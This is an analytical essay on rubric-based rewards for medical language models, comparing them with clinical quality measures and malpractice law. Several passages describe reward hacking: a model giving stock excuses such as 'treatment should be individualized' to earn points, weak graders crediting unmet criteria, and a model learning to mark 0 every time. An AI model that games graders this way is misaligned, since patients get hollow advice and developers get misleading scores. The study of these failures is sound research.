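The model with the perfect rubric score is less accurate than the one that corrects 300 errors and makes 100 of its own. The rubric also gives the same score to the best and worst of the three. If the physicians scored lower partly because they dissented, nobody could tell from the score whether that dissent was good.

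As in ClinConsensus, most of the points that physicians lost were probably lost because their answers were short, not because they departed from consensus. Clinicians' reference answers for WHBench averaged 94 words, whereas Maurya and colleagues give 200 to 500 words as the typical length of a model's answer. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, but the adjustment cannot add content that a physician left out. The benchmark also overrepresents difficult conversations, and about a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in models.

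The models' higher scores still have some value, since a patient benefits from an answer that mentions a drug interaction. But the scores are lower on the decisions where dissent matters most. InclusionMed, a project that compares medical models across several benchmarks, broke down the HealthBench Professional results by type of task. All ten of its highest-ranked models did better on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions, and median scores were lower for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis.

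To test whether a model can improve on the consensus, researchers need an answer key that does not depend on it, which diagnostic cases sometimes provide. InclusionMed's own benchmark, DxFiles, uses 312 published hospital cases and withholds the final diagnosis. An answer passes only if it names the right disease and makes no unsupported diagnostic claims, even if most doctors would have guessed something else. Treatment questions are harder to score this way because researchers cannot observe how a patient who received one drug would have responded to another.

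## Doctors who depart from the standard: quality measures and courts

Health systems scored doctors against written criteria long before anyone scored language models that way. A quality measure specifies something that should happen for a certain kind of patient, such as a yearly blood test, and a practice's score is the share of eligible patients for whom it happened. Insurers and regulators may publish the scores or tie payments to them. Unless the measure allows exceptions, a doctor who skipped the test for a good reason gets the same score as one who forgot it. Courts face the same problem in individual negligence cases, and they have spent decades working out when a doctor may follow a minority medical opinion.

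The case for quality measures is strong. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites research in which only one diabetic patient in four received the recommended number of yearly tests. Much of this shortfall was probably due to oversight rather than deliberate choice, and measures can reduce oversight. But two American measures also pressured doctors who had good reasons not to follow them.

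### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2004 Houck and colleagues reported on 13,771 older Medicare patients with pneumonia who had not taken antibiotics before reaching the hospital. Of those who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who received them later. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set a quality standard with a four-hour limit for giving antibiotics.

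A difference of about one percentage point in an observational study is weak support for a deadline. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes that patients with unusual symptoms and patients in crowded emergency departments tend to wait longer for antibiotics. If those patients also die more often for other reasons, the observational study overstated the benefit of speed. It could also have understated the benefit, because the sickest patients in the researchers' own department seemed to get treatment fastest.

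The measure also counted only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia. A doctor who waited for an X-ray could miss the deadline if the patient turned out to have pneumonia. Giving antibiotics at once to a patient with heart failure did not affect the hospital's score, because the measure excluded that patient. Waiting was therefore the only choice that could lower the score, even though it was defensible for a stable patient with a cough and an unclear diagnosis.

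Kanwar and colleagues compared 518 patients admitted to one hospital for suspected pneumonia in 2003, before the four-hour limit, and in 2005, after it. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Other changes between the two years may have contributed to these differences.

Doctors also misdiagnose pneumonia when they face no deadline. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* covers 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia at 48 Michigan hospitals between 2017 and 2020. By a national standard, 12% of them should not have been diagnosed with it, mostly because their scans did not support the diagnosis.

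The Joint Commission extended the limit to six hours around 2007, although there was little evidence for that number either. Medicare dropped the measure around 2012. Some newer measures target overuse instead. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) describes one that counts patients who stay on antibiotics beyond five days without a good reason. In the hospitals where it was tested, an average of 40% to 55% of eligible patients did. A hospital could do well on both the old and new measures, because they concern opposite ends of treatment, but the priority has clearly changed.

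### A blood sugar target of 7%

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Trials in the 1990s showed that lowering blood sugar reduces diabetic damage to the eyes and kidneys, and American guidelines recommended an HbA1c below 7% for most adults with diabetes. In 2006 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), whose measures are used to compare American health plans, began to track the share of diabetic patients who reached that level.

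The guidelines had allowed a looser target for some patients, including those with a history of severe low blood sugar or a limited life expectancy. The measure kept the 7% target but left out most of this flexibility. A doctor who followed the guidelines by aiming for 7.5% in a frail 75-year-old still lowered the plan's score.

The ACCORD trial then tested how far doctors should lower blood sugar. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Investigators randomly assigned them to a hemoglobin A1c target below 6% or one between 7.0% and 7.9%. In February 2008, after an average of three and a half years, the investigators stopped the intensive treatment because more patients were dying in that group than in the other.

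| | Intensive target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Typical HbA1c reached | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Deaths | 257 (5.0%) | 203 (4.0%) |
| Low blood sugar needing medical help | 10.5% | 3.5% |

In ACCORD, the hazard ratio for death with intensive rather than standard treatment was 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). A health plan that treated similar patients the way ACCORD treated its standard group would have scored poorly on the NCQA measure, but about 10 more in every 1,000 patients would have survived than under intensive treatment.

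Still, ACCORD did not show that 7% was the wrong target, because its intensive target was lower and its patients had typically had diabetes for ten years. Another large trial, ADVANCE, aimed for 6.5% or less and found no increase in deaths. A 7% target remained reasonable for a younger person with a recent diagnosis. In line with this, the NCQA limited the 7% measure to patients under 65 without heart disease or certain other serious conditions, and added a measure with a target below 8% for a broader group.

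Under a fixed threshold, credit may also not match how much a patient benefits. Lowering a patient's HbA1c from 7.2% to 6.9% earned full credit, while lowering it from 11% to 8% earned none, although the second patient almost certainly gained more. Pass/fail rubric criteria have the same problem.

### Exception reporting in Britain

Britain tried to design quality measures that allowed for good reasons to depart from the standard. In 2004 it introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays family doctors for meeting targets. *Mind the gap!* reports an estimated cost of £1.8 billion a year and payments equal to about a quarter of a typical family doctor's income in the first year. The framework had 1,050 points, 550 of them for clinical care. From 2005–06 a point was worth £124.60 to a typical practice, so a perfect score would have brought in about £131,000.

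Practices could remove a patient from a target by filing an exception report. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* lists the permitted reasons: the patient did not come in for review, could not take the drug because of side effects or another condition, was already on the highest tolerable dose, or needed a service that was unavailable. A patient could also refuse, which the rules called "informed dissent", as long as the doctor recorded it. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* adds patients who had recently joined the practice or been diagnosed.

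The calculation excluded excepted patients. Suppose a practice had 100 patients with diabetes, and 70 reached the target. If 10 of the others had valid exceptions, the practice's score rose from 70% to 70/90, or 78%. But if the practice also excepted 10 patients whom it had neglected, its score rose to 70/80, or 88%.

Doctors used exceptions sparingly. The median exception rate was below 6% after the first year, and a typical practice excepted about 8% of patients from the yearly dementia review. Local health bodies monitored the rates, and unusually high or low rates warranted a check of the data. Practices could also miss some patients without reporting exceptions. According to *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (2012), they could earn the maximum payment by reaching 90% of patients or fewer, depending on the target.

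Researchers disagree about how much gaming took place. The 2012 article concludes that studies had not substantiated fears of inappropriate exceptions. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, reports that gaming was possible and that doctors were slightly more likely to except patients who were older or poorer or who had several illnesses. Excepted patients were also more likely to die in the following year. Doctors may have been sensibly sparing dying patients from pointless tests, or they may have been giving up on people who needed more care. Both probably happened, but the rates alone cannot show how often.

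*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (2024) found that practices that had left the scheme, and so no longer had the same financial reason to file exceptions, tended to have lower exception rates. This could mean that some of the practices that stayed were gaming the scheme, but those that left may simply have stopped doing the paperwork. The study had no data on whether individual exceptions were clinically justified.

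Exception reporting seems to have worked reasonably well, since most practices did not except large numbers of patients despite the size of the payment scheme. This was partly because doctors had professional reputations to protect, and a false entry in a patient's record could cause them trouble later. A language model in training has no such reason to hold back. If a criterion accepts justified departures and certain excuses reliably earn points, the model may learn to give those excuses even when they are false.

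### English law: Bolam and Bolitho

A quality measure is based on a doctor's average performance, but a negligence claim concerns one patient. The patient must prove that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused an injury.

The best-known English test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, and others thought they carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

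A doctor who departs from the usual practice therefore needs the support of other responsible doctors, who can be a minority. Critics objected that almost any defendant could find a few supportive experts. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that these experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion with a logical basis. A judge may reject a conclusion that lacks one.

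The Lords expected judges to do this rarely, and they did not do it in *Bolitho* itself. A two-year-old boy had trouble breathing, a doctor failed to come, and the boy suffered brain damage. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube in the boy's airway. The Lords found the defense expert's reasons logical, and the family lost.

Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a different rule has governed disclosure, and doctors must tell patients about the material risks of the recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. By contrast, the beta-blocker rubric constructed earlier scores silence about the drug higher than an explanation.

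### American law: counting the doctors who agree

In most businesses, following an industry custom does not protect a defendant from a negligence claim, because a whole industry can be careless. American courts traditionally made an exception for doctors and let medical custom define the standard of care. Peters quotes a Wisconsin case in which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". By 2000, about 40% of states had moved to judging doctors by what a reasonable physician would have done.

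Where custom sets the standard, many states allow a doctor who departs from it a defense if a "respectable minority" of doctors supports the treatment or if there are "two schools of thought". Courts have disagreed about how much support is enough, as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Jones v. Chidester* (1992) shows. In 1979 a surgeon operated on Billy Jones's leg, using a tourniquet to keep blood out of the way. Jones later had nerve damage and a dropped foot. Experts disagreed about whether the technique was acceptable. The trial judge told the jury to clear the surgeon if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported it, and the jury cleared him.

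The state's supreme court ordered a new trial. It held that a "considerable number" of recognized and respected professionals must favor the treatment, which can be less than a majority but more than a "small minority." Quality of support was not enough, because the doctrine is a complete defense to a malpractice claim. The court declined to give a figure and required the doctor to prove that the school of thought exists. According to the opinion, Arizona, Florida and several other states require only a respectable minority or an accepted method.

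*Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the case, identifies a third test, based on what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do. It also describes a Pennsylvania ruling that the doctrine covers disagreements about treatment but not about diagnosis. This distinction is awkward because the right treatment often depends on the diagnosis, as it did for the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet.

These tests would probably protect different doctors in the cases above. A cardiologist who leaves out a beta-blocker for the 62-year-old man could find many colleagues who agree and would probably pass every test. In late 2008, an allergist who recommended early peanut after a skin test might have had a respectable minority behind her, but perhaps not a considerable number. The doctors who gave ivacaftor to a cystic fibrosis carrier would have had trouble passing any test that counts supporters,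 because few doctors had tried it. Yet all of these doctors could give reasons that another specialist would recognize. Counting supporters works well for established disputes but badly when the evidence is new or the patient is unusual.

### The 2024 Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarize areas of law and often influence courts. Its members approved one on medical malpractice in 2024, according to the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* page. Section 5 defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. This standard depends on what other doctors consider competent, which may differ from what they usually do.

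Peters, who advised the drafters, argues that this improves on a custom-based rule because it gives more protection to doctors who adopt a scientifically sound treatment early and less to those who stick with a discredited practice, since a patient can now challenge the custom itself. A doctor who departs from custom therefore needs credible expert evidence that peers would regard the care as competent, but doesn't have to show that many of them provide it.

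States can adopt, change or ignore the restatement. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The ALI Adviser reports that in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court cited the restatement for the point that malpractice law sometimes lets patients consent to care that departs from the prevailing standard.

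### Why following a guideline counts for more than departing from one

Under section 6(b) of the restatement, if a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline, that can be enough for a jury to find the care acceptable. A patient who shows only that the doctor departed from a guideline has not proved negligence.

*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates the difference with mammograms. In line with US Preventive Services Task Force guidance, a doctor tells a woman at low risk that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer, and she sues.

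If the plaintiff has an expert who testifies that yearly scans are better, the doctor can answer with the task force's guideline alone, and the jury decides. But if she has no expert and relies on an American Cancer Society recommendation for yearly scans, her claim fails for lack of evidence, even though that guideline also comes from a respected body.

A patient must prove that the care met no acceptable standard, so evidence that it met one defeats the claim, while evidence that it missed one leaves open whether it met another. Hall adds that guidelines often describe ideal care, whereas negligence law sets a minimum. Courts treat drug labels similarly. Following the label is initial evidence of proper care, but prescribing off-label doesn't prove negligence without expert testimony.

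Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, call the provision unfair because it gives doctors a defense without giving patients an equivalent way to prove their claims. They also argue that many guidelines conflict with one another or reflect conflicts of interest, and that no court had adopted such a rule. All three authors have a stake in the dispute. Hall helped write the restatement, and Stewart and Peck are prominent lawyers for patients.

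Hall has the stronger logical argument, because the burden of proof makes the two kinds of evidence unequal. But Stewart and Peck's doubts about guidelines deserve more weight than Hall gives them. Many recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and some outlast the evidence for them. Under the restatement, the patient's experts can challenge the guideline, which partly addresses this problem. The protection that guidelines give doctors is also far from complete in practice. Hall cites a trial in which a jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a prostate cancer blood test.

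### A rubric has no such asymmetry

Suppose a rubric gives 8 of 24 points for recommending yearly mammograms, following the American Cancer Society. An answer that recommends a scan every two years and meets every other criterion scores 16/24, or 0.67. In Hall's example, the same guideline without an expert was not enough to bring the doctor before a jury. Under the rubric, the answer loses a third of the points without anyone having to show that it is unacceptable or would cause harm. Kaul and Khurshid mention AMEGA, a medical benchmark that scores models specifically on adherence to guidelines. Such a benchmark counts departures as failures by design.

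Courts and rubrics also treat doubtful cases differently. Peters reviews studies in which independent physicians rated the strength of malpractice claims that went before juries. Doctors won between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cases that those physicians considered toss-ups. When experts are evenly divided about an answer, a rubric gives the points to answers that agree with whichever side wrote the criterion.

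However, doctors also won about half of the cases that the reviewers thought patients should have won. A developer who copied the courts' leniency would probably accept many bad answers along with the defensible ones.

The comparison with courts also fails because a court hears one case at a time, with experts on both sides and a right to appeal. Billy Jones had his operation in 1979, and 13 years later the Pennsylvania court sent his case back for another trial. Scoring 16 answers to every HealthBench question would take about 777,000 verdicts on individual criteria, far too many to hold a hearing for each, and a developer may repeat the scoring many times. Quality measures are the closer parallel in this respect, because they also apply fixed criteria to large numbers of cases without hearing argument.

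Wrongly rewarding a model for departing from the standard could do more harm than wrongly clearing one doctor, because the reward changes a model that may answer the same question for thousands of people. A ruling in favor of one surgeon may reassure some others, but it does not make them use a tourniquet the same way.

A court decides whether care was bad enough to require compensation, and it can find two opposite treatments acceptable without choosing between them. A rubric, however, has to rank answers. A developer may reasonably prefer the guideline's answer to another acceptable one, and taking a few points off for the second doesn't imply negligence. But as the beta-blocker example showed, training can turn even a small preference into near-total avoidance of the other answer, which is much harsher than what a doctor faces when a court finds their care acceptable.

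## Giving credit to more than one answer

Like a court, a rubric can accept either of two opposite treatments if its author writes it to do so. The author can list every acceptable answer, or accept a departure that comes with a good reason. A developer can also leave contested criteria out of the reward, or give each answer partial credit according to how many experts on a panel chose it.

The table shows these repairs applied to the beta-blocker rubric for the 62-year-old man. Every repaired version drops the −7 line. "Share after training" assumes a model that initially called the drug unnecessary in 30% of its answers and recommended it in the rest, and was then trained on the plain objective with β = 0.2. The last column assumes a GRPO group of eight answers, two of which call the drug unnecessary, with all eight otherwise scoring the same.

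| Version of the rubric | Recommends the drug | Calls it unnecessary | Does not mention it | Share after training | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.667 | 1.8% | −1.73 |
| Lists both answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 30% | 0 |
| Accepts a reasoned departure | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.53 without a reason) | 0.53 | 30% (3.9%) | 0 (−1.73) |
| Contested lines removed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% | 0 |
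| Credit by panel share, 9 to 6 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 16% | −1.73 |

Only full credit or removal ends the pressure against the alternative. Partial credit weakens it under the plain objective and does nothing under GRPO.

### Listing the acceptable answers

The new criterion might give 8 points to an answer that recommends a beta-blocker or explains that the man can do without one because his heart pumps normally and he has no other reason to take it. Both answers then score 17/17. An answer that doesn't mention beta-blockers scores 9/17, so it no longer scores higher than one that explains leaving them out. If the author forgot to delete the −7 line, the alternative would score 17/24, or 0.71, and training would still cut its share from 30% to about 9%.

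Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of splitting the "at least one of the following" criteria in HealthBench Professional. They turned a criterion worth *P* points with *N* alternatives into *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* points each, then had the same grader mark the same answers again. An answer that satisfied one of two alternatives now earned half the points instead of all of them.

In the conversations that contained such a list, scores fell by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded them. Scores on criteria that required "all of the following" rose by 18.9 points because an answer could now earn partial credit. If the grader had only become stricter, both would have fallen. The ranking of six models did not change.

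Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate items. Separating them makes sense for "all of" criteria, but it would undo this repair. The beta-blocker criterion would become two items, one worth 4 points for recommending the drug and one worth 4 for explaining why he can do without it. Each good answer would drop to 13/17, or 0.76, and only an answer that did both would score 1.0. Training would then favor answers that both recommend the drug and call it unnecessary.

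They acknowledge that the rubric's author may have intended "at least one of", and that only clinicians can decide. In 52 of the 219 lists that they could split automatically, the answer had satisfied exactly one item. Nobody has sorted those lists, but some probably contain real clinical alternatives, and others are lists of examples, such as warning signs, of which a thorough answer should give several.

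Splitting a penalty that lists several faults can help a minority answer, because without the split, an answer that commits any one of the faults loses all the points. For example, a single deduction covering both "calls the drug unnecessary" and "tells him to stop taking aspirin" would penalize a defensible answer as heavily as a dangerous one. Splitting raised most models' scores on MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional.

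Listing several acceptable answers also encourages a model to mention all of them. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the medical blogger allenlimd, makes this complaint about a test on which an AI scored 89% and physicians 34%. The test's rubric added points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests, so an answer that listed everything would do well. An "at least one of" criterion gives no extra credit for a longer list, but an answer that names every option will still include an accepted one. Rubric writers can prevent this by requiring the answer to recommend one course or say what the choice depends on.

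The more basic limit is that rubric authors can list only the alternatives they know about. Hardly any would have listed ivacaftor for a woman with pancreatitis who did not have cystic fibrosis.

### Accepting a departure that comes with a reason

A more flexible criterion would give the 8 points for recommending a beta-blocker or for giving a sound reason, specific to this patient, to leave it out. It can credit an answer the author never imagined. An answer that only tells the man he doesn't need the drug would still miss those 8 points and score 9/17. British exception reporting worked on the same principle, but it relied on doctors with reputations to protect.

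Some evidence suggests that people's reasons for their answers are informative. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson had 209 medical students explain their answers to a practice test that a panel of experts had also taken. The students' reasoning matched the experts' for 99.6% of answers that earned full credit and 99.4% of those that earned partial credit. It was faulty for 99.0% of answers that earned no credit. These rates deserve some suspicion because they are so high and one of the researchers judged the explanations. Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier project with trainee pediatricians that found sound reasoning behind some low-scoring answers and faulty reasoning behind some high-scoring ones, which is the situation this kind of criterion is meant for.

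Unlike the students, a model in training gains from an explanation that merely sounds good. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often models learn to satisfy the grader without meeting the criterion. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
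|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, roughly two-thirds of the model's apparent gains were not real. The three stronger models could also be wrong, but requiring all three to agree makes the count conservative. With the strong grader, the problem persisted but stopped growing.

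Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 32.9%, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification. Both errors are likely with a criterion that accepts reasoned departures, because the answer must give a reason and the reason must be sound and fit the patient. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but for nearly the same mix of causes, so a better grader would probably still make more errors on these criteria than on simple ones.

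The model might support its advice against the drug with a stock reason, such as "treatment should be individualized". A careful grader gives that answer 0.53, and with β at 0.2, training cuts its odds relative to the consensus answer to about a tenth of their original value. If the grader accepts the stock reason half the time, the average reward is 0.76 and the odds fall only to about a third. If the grader always accepts it, training doesn't discourage the answer.

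In this example the excuse never beats the consensus answer, because recommending a beta-blocker is easy. The danger is greater when the criterion is hard to meet. In the sodium bicarbonate question from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model that doesn't know the expected dose could write that the dose depends on the patient and get the points for a reasoned departure. Such a criterion could teach a model to avoid difficult specifics, which would be worse than losing a few minority opinions.

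Reward hacking in these experiments also went beyond grading errors. Judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, as a line that rewards giving a reason would. The trained model met more of those criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%), but slightly fewer of the ones about being correct or leaving something out.

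Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to notice the problem without a panel of stronger judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. A developer can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the model has learned to fake.

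Requiring the answer to cite new evidence is not enough either. When Zeng and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B a guideline change that replaced one recommendation with another, it identified the change 94.5% of the time but applied it fully only 41.1%. Common errors included missing a critical qualification and misstating which patients were eligible. An answer could correctly cite the pooled beta-blocker analysis and then apply it to a man with an ejection fraction of 45%, for whom the evidence favors the drug.

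The safest version therefore lists the facts that the reason must include, so that a grader can check them one at a time. For this patient, those are an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no heart failure, abnormal rhythms, chest pain or uncontrolled blood pressure. But an author who lists these facts has nearly gone back to listing the acceptable answers, and loses much of the flexibility that made this repair attractive.

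### Leaving contested criteria out of the reward

Removing both beta-blocker lines leaves 9 points for the other drugs and follow-up. Every answer that meets those criteria scores 1.0, whatever it says about beta-blockers. Nobody has to judge anyone's reasons, and the developer can still use the deleted lines to test how the model's advice changes.

But the rubric then no longer penalizes bad answers on that point. An answer that falsely told the man that trials have shown beta-blockers to be deadly for patients like him would also score 1.0.

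*When Rubrics Fail* provides the best evidence on this drawback, from a test on pairs of correct and false answers in the MedHallu dataset. The more specific the rubric, the less the result depended on the strength of the grader, because the grader no longer had to know the medicine. In the most specific rubrics, 79% of the criteria checked particular facts, and those criteria were twice as likely as the others to distinguish the correct answer from the false one.

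As described earlier, removing them lowered the score for telling the hardest pairs apart from 0.792 to 0.662, mostly because of ties:

| Hardest pairs | With fact-checking criteria | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer scores higher | 77% | 47% |
| Tie | 4% | 39% |
| False answer scores higher | 19% | 14% |

The rubric mostly stopped scoring true and false answers differently, though it did not start scoring false ones higher. When the two tie in training, the scores don't steer the model away from the false answer.

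A careful developer would lose less than this, because the experiment removed about four-fifths of the criteria and most specific facts are not in dispute. The beta-blocker rubric could stop grading the decision about the drug and keep a criterion both camps accept, such as a deduction for misstating what the trials found. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that criteria written for known kinds of error caught more of those errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

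An answer that never mentions beta-blockers now scores as well as one that discusses them, which is another concern. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. Replacing the deleted lines with 8 points for discussing whether he needs the drug would give 17/17 to both answers that discuss it and 9/17 to one that doesn't mention it.

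The developer also has to know which criteria are contested. Model judges agree poorly about which criteria are too rigid, and two physicians may disagree on a verdict for reasons unrelated to medical opinion. Asking a panel of specialists how they would treat the patient is a more direct way to find out.

### Partial credit by panel share

Medical schools already score some exams with such panels. In a script concordance test, students read a short case and judge how a new fact affects a possible diagnosis or treatment. For example, a 45-year-old man has chest pain and is short of breath, and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor then finds that one leg is swollen, with dilated veins. The student rates how this finding changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

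There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the same test, and each answer earns

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{panelists who chose this answer}}{\text{panelists who chose the most popular answer}}$$

If seven of ten panelists choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0, then +2 earns 1 point, +1 earns 0.29 and 0 earns 0.14. An answer no panelist chose earns nothing. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) explains that the less popular answers reflect differences of interpretation that may still be clinically valuable.

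Suppose 15 cardiologists consider the 62-year-old man, and 9 would prescribe a beta-blocker while 6 would not. Recommending the drug earns all 8 points, and calling it unnecessary earns 6/9 of them, or 5.33. Without the −7 line, the answer that calls the drug unnecessary scores 14.33/17, or 0.84.

Even with partial credit, the gap of 0.157 reduces the alternative's share of the model's answers from 30% to about 16% with β at 0.2, and to about 8% with β at 0.1. Both are well below the 40% of panelists who hold that view. To reach 40% with β at 0.2, the alternative would have to score about 0.09 higher than the majority answer. Partial credit in an exam measures how well a student's judgment matches the panel's, but as a reward it teaches the model to choose the most popular answer.

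GRPO removes even the partial protection, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels out the size of the gap. Each minority answer has an advantage of −1.73, the same as under the original rubric, and would still have that advantage if the panel had split 8 to 7.

A related idea is to average over several experts' rubrics. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single version of a rubric, and their general reward formula averages over many versions. If each of the 15 cardiologists wrote a rubric that gave 8 points to their own choice, the gap would shrink to 0.094 and the alternative would keep a share of about 21%. Under GRPO, the alternative's advantage would again be −1.73.

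Chance also affects who sits on the panel. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends 10 to 20 members, with 15 for important exams, and reports little gain in reliability beyond 20. But if 40% of all cardiologists would leave out the drug, about one in five randomly chosen panels of 15 would have a majority for leaving it out. Who happened to be invited would then determine which answer earned full credit and in which direction training pushed the model. A view held by 10% of specialists would have no supporter on about one panel in five, and would earn no credit on those panels.

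### Criticisms of the test

The scoring method has serious critics within medical education. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, conclude that it "cannot be recommended". They found that reliability studies had generally ignored differences between panels and between panelists, as well as changes in a person's answers between sittings.

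They also found logical inconsistencies in the scoring. In a hypothetical panel where seven members choose +2, one chooses +1 and two choose 0, a student who answers 0 earns more than one who answers +1, although +1 is closer to the answer most panelists chose.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging finding came from reanalyzing an earlier test. A student who marked 0 for every question would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. The way test writers select questions, together with a statistical quirk of the format, gives extreme answers less credit on average than answers near the middle. Few students would discover this, but reinforcement learning is good at finding such strategies. A model trained on these scores could learn to mark 0 every time, as if new information never changed anything.

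The test is also less suited to real controversies than it seems, because test writers usually remove them. Fournier and colleagues treat very wide disagreement on the panel as noise. Wan and colleagues changed or discarded any question on which the panel split into two camps or spread evenly across the scale. *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students*, a project with physical therapy students, discarded questions that split the panel between −2 and +2, as well as questions on which everyone agreed. These rules might have excluded the beta-blocker question.

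A panel can only report what its members believe. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, notes that its scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an external standard. A panel of allergists in 2000 would have given no credit to the argument for introducing peanut early, and the evidence at the time would have supported that decision. In late 2008, a panel might have given the argument a little credit, but probably less than it deserved.

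Researchers have used the test to evaluate language models, though not to train them in these cases. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 comparison by McCoy and colleagues on 750 questions from 10 datasets. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 10 models at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified physicians.

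Those models are now well out of date, but their pattern of mistakes is still useful. Models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom recognized that a new fact was irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, which is plausible. But the scoring method gives anyone less credit for extreme answers, so the test itself may cause part of the shortfall. It may also cause part of the gap between models and physicians if physicians simply use the scale more cautiously.

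*ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark based on emergency room notes, uses the same question format but different scoring. Two emergency physicians annotated each step, a third settled their disagreements, and the consensus became the answer key. This is simpler to run, but minority answers no longer get any credit.

### Rating each option separately

Asking panelists only for their own choice doesn't show whether they would accept the other one. A cardiologist who prescribes beta-blockers may consider leaving them out reasonable or dangerous, and a 9 to 6 split looks the same in either case.

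The NOHARM benchmark instead uses separate ratings for each option. Wu and colleagues started from 100 cases based on real written consultations at Stanford. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians and models merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

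| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Benefits outweigh harms | Leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither including it nor leaving it out |
| 1 to 3 | Harms outweigh benefits | Including it |

The severity of an error depends on how far the option's rating is from the midpoint, so leaving out an option rated 9 is a severe error and leaving out one rated 7 is a mild one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. The main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain options at one-third. The physicians could also mark two options as equivalent, such as two suitable antibiotics.

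This scale separates questions that an ordinary rubric weight combines. If the panel rated a beta-blocker at 5 for the 62-year-old man, neither prescribing it nor leaving it out would be an error. If the panel rated it at 7, leaving it out would be a mild error, with 1/24 of the weight of a severe one. An author who gives the same drug +8 in an ordinary rubric is saying that an answer fails without it.

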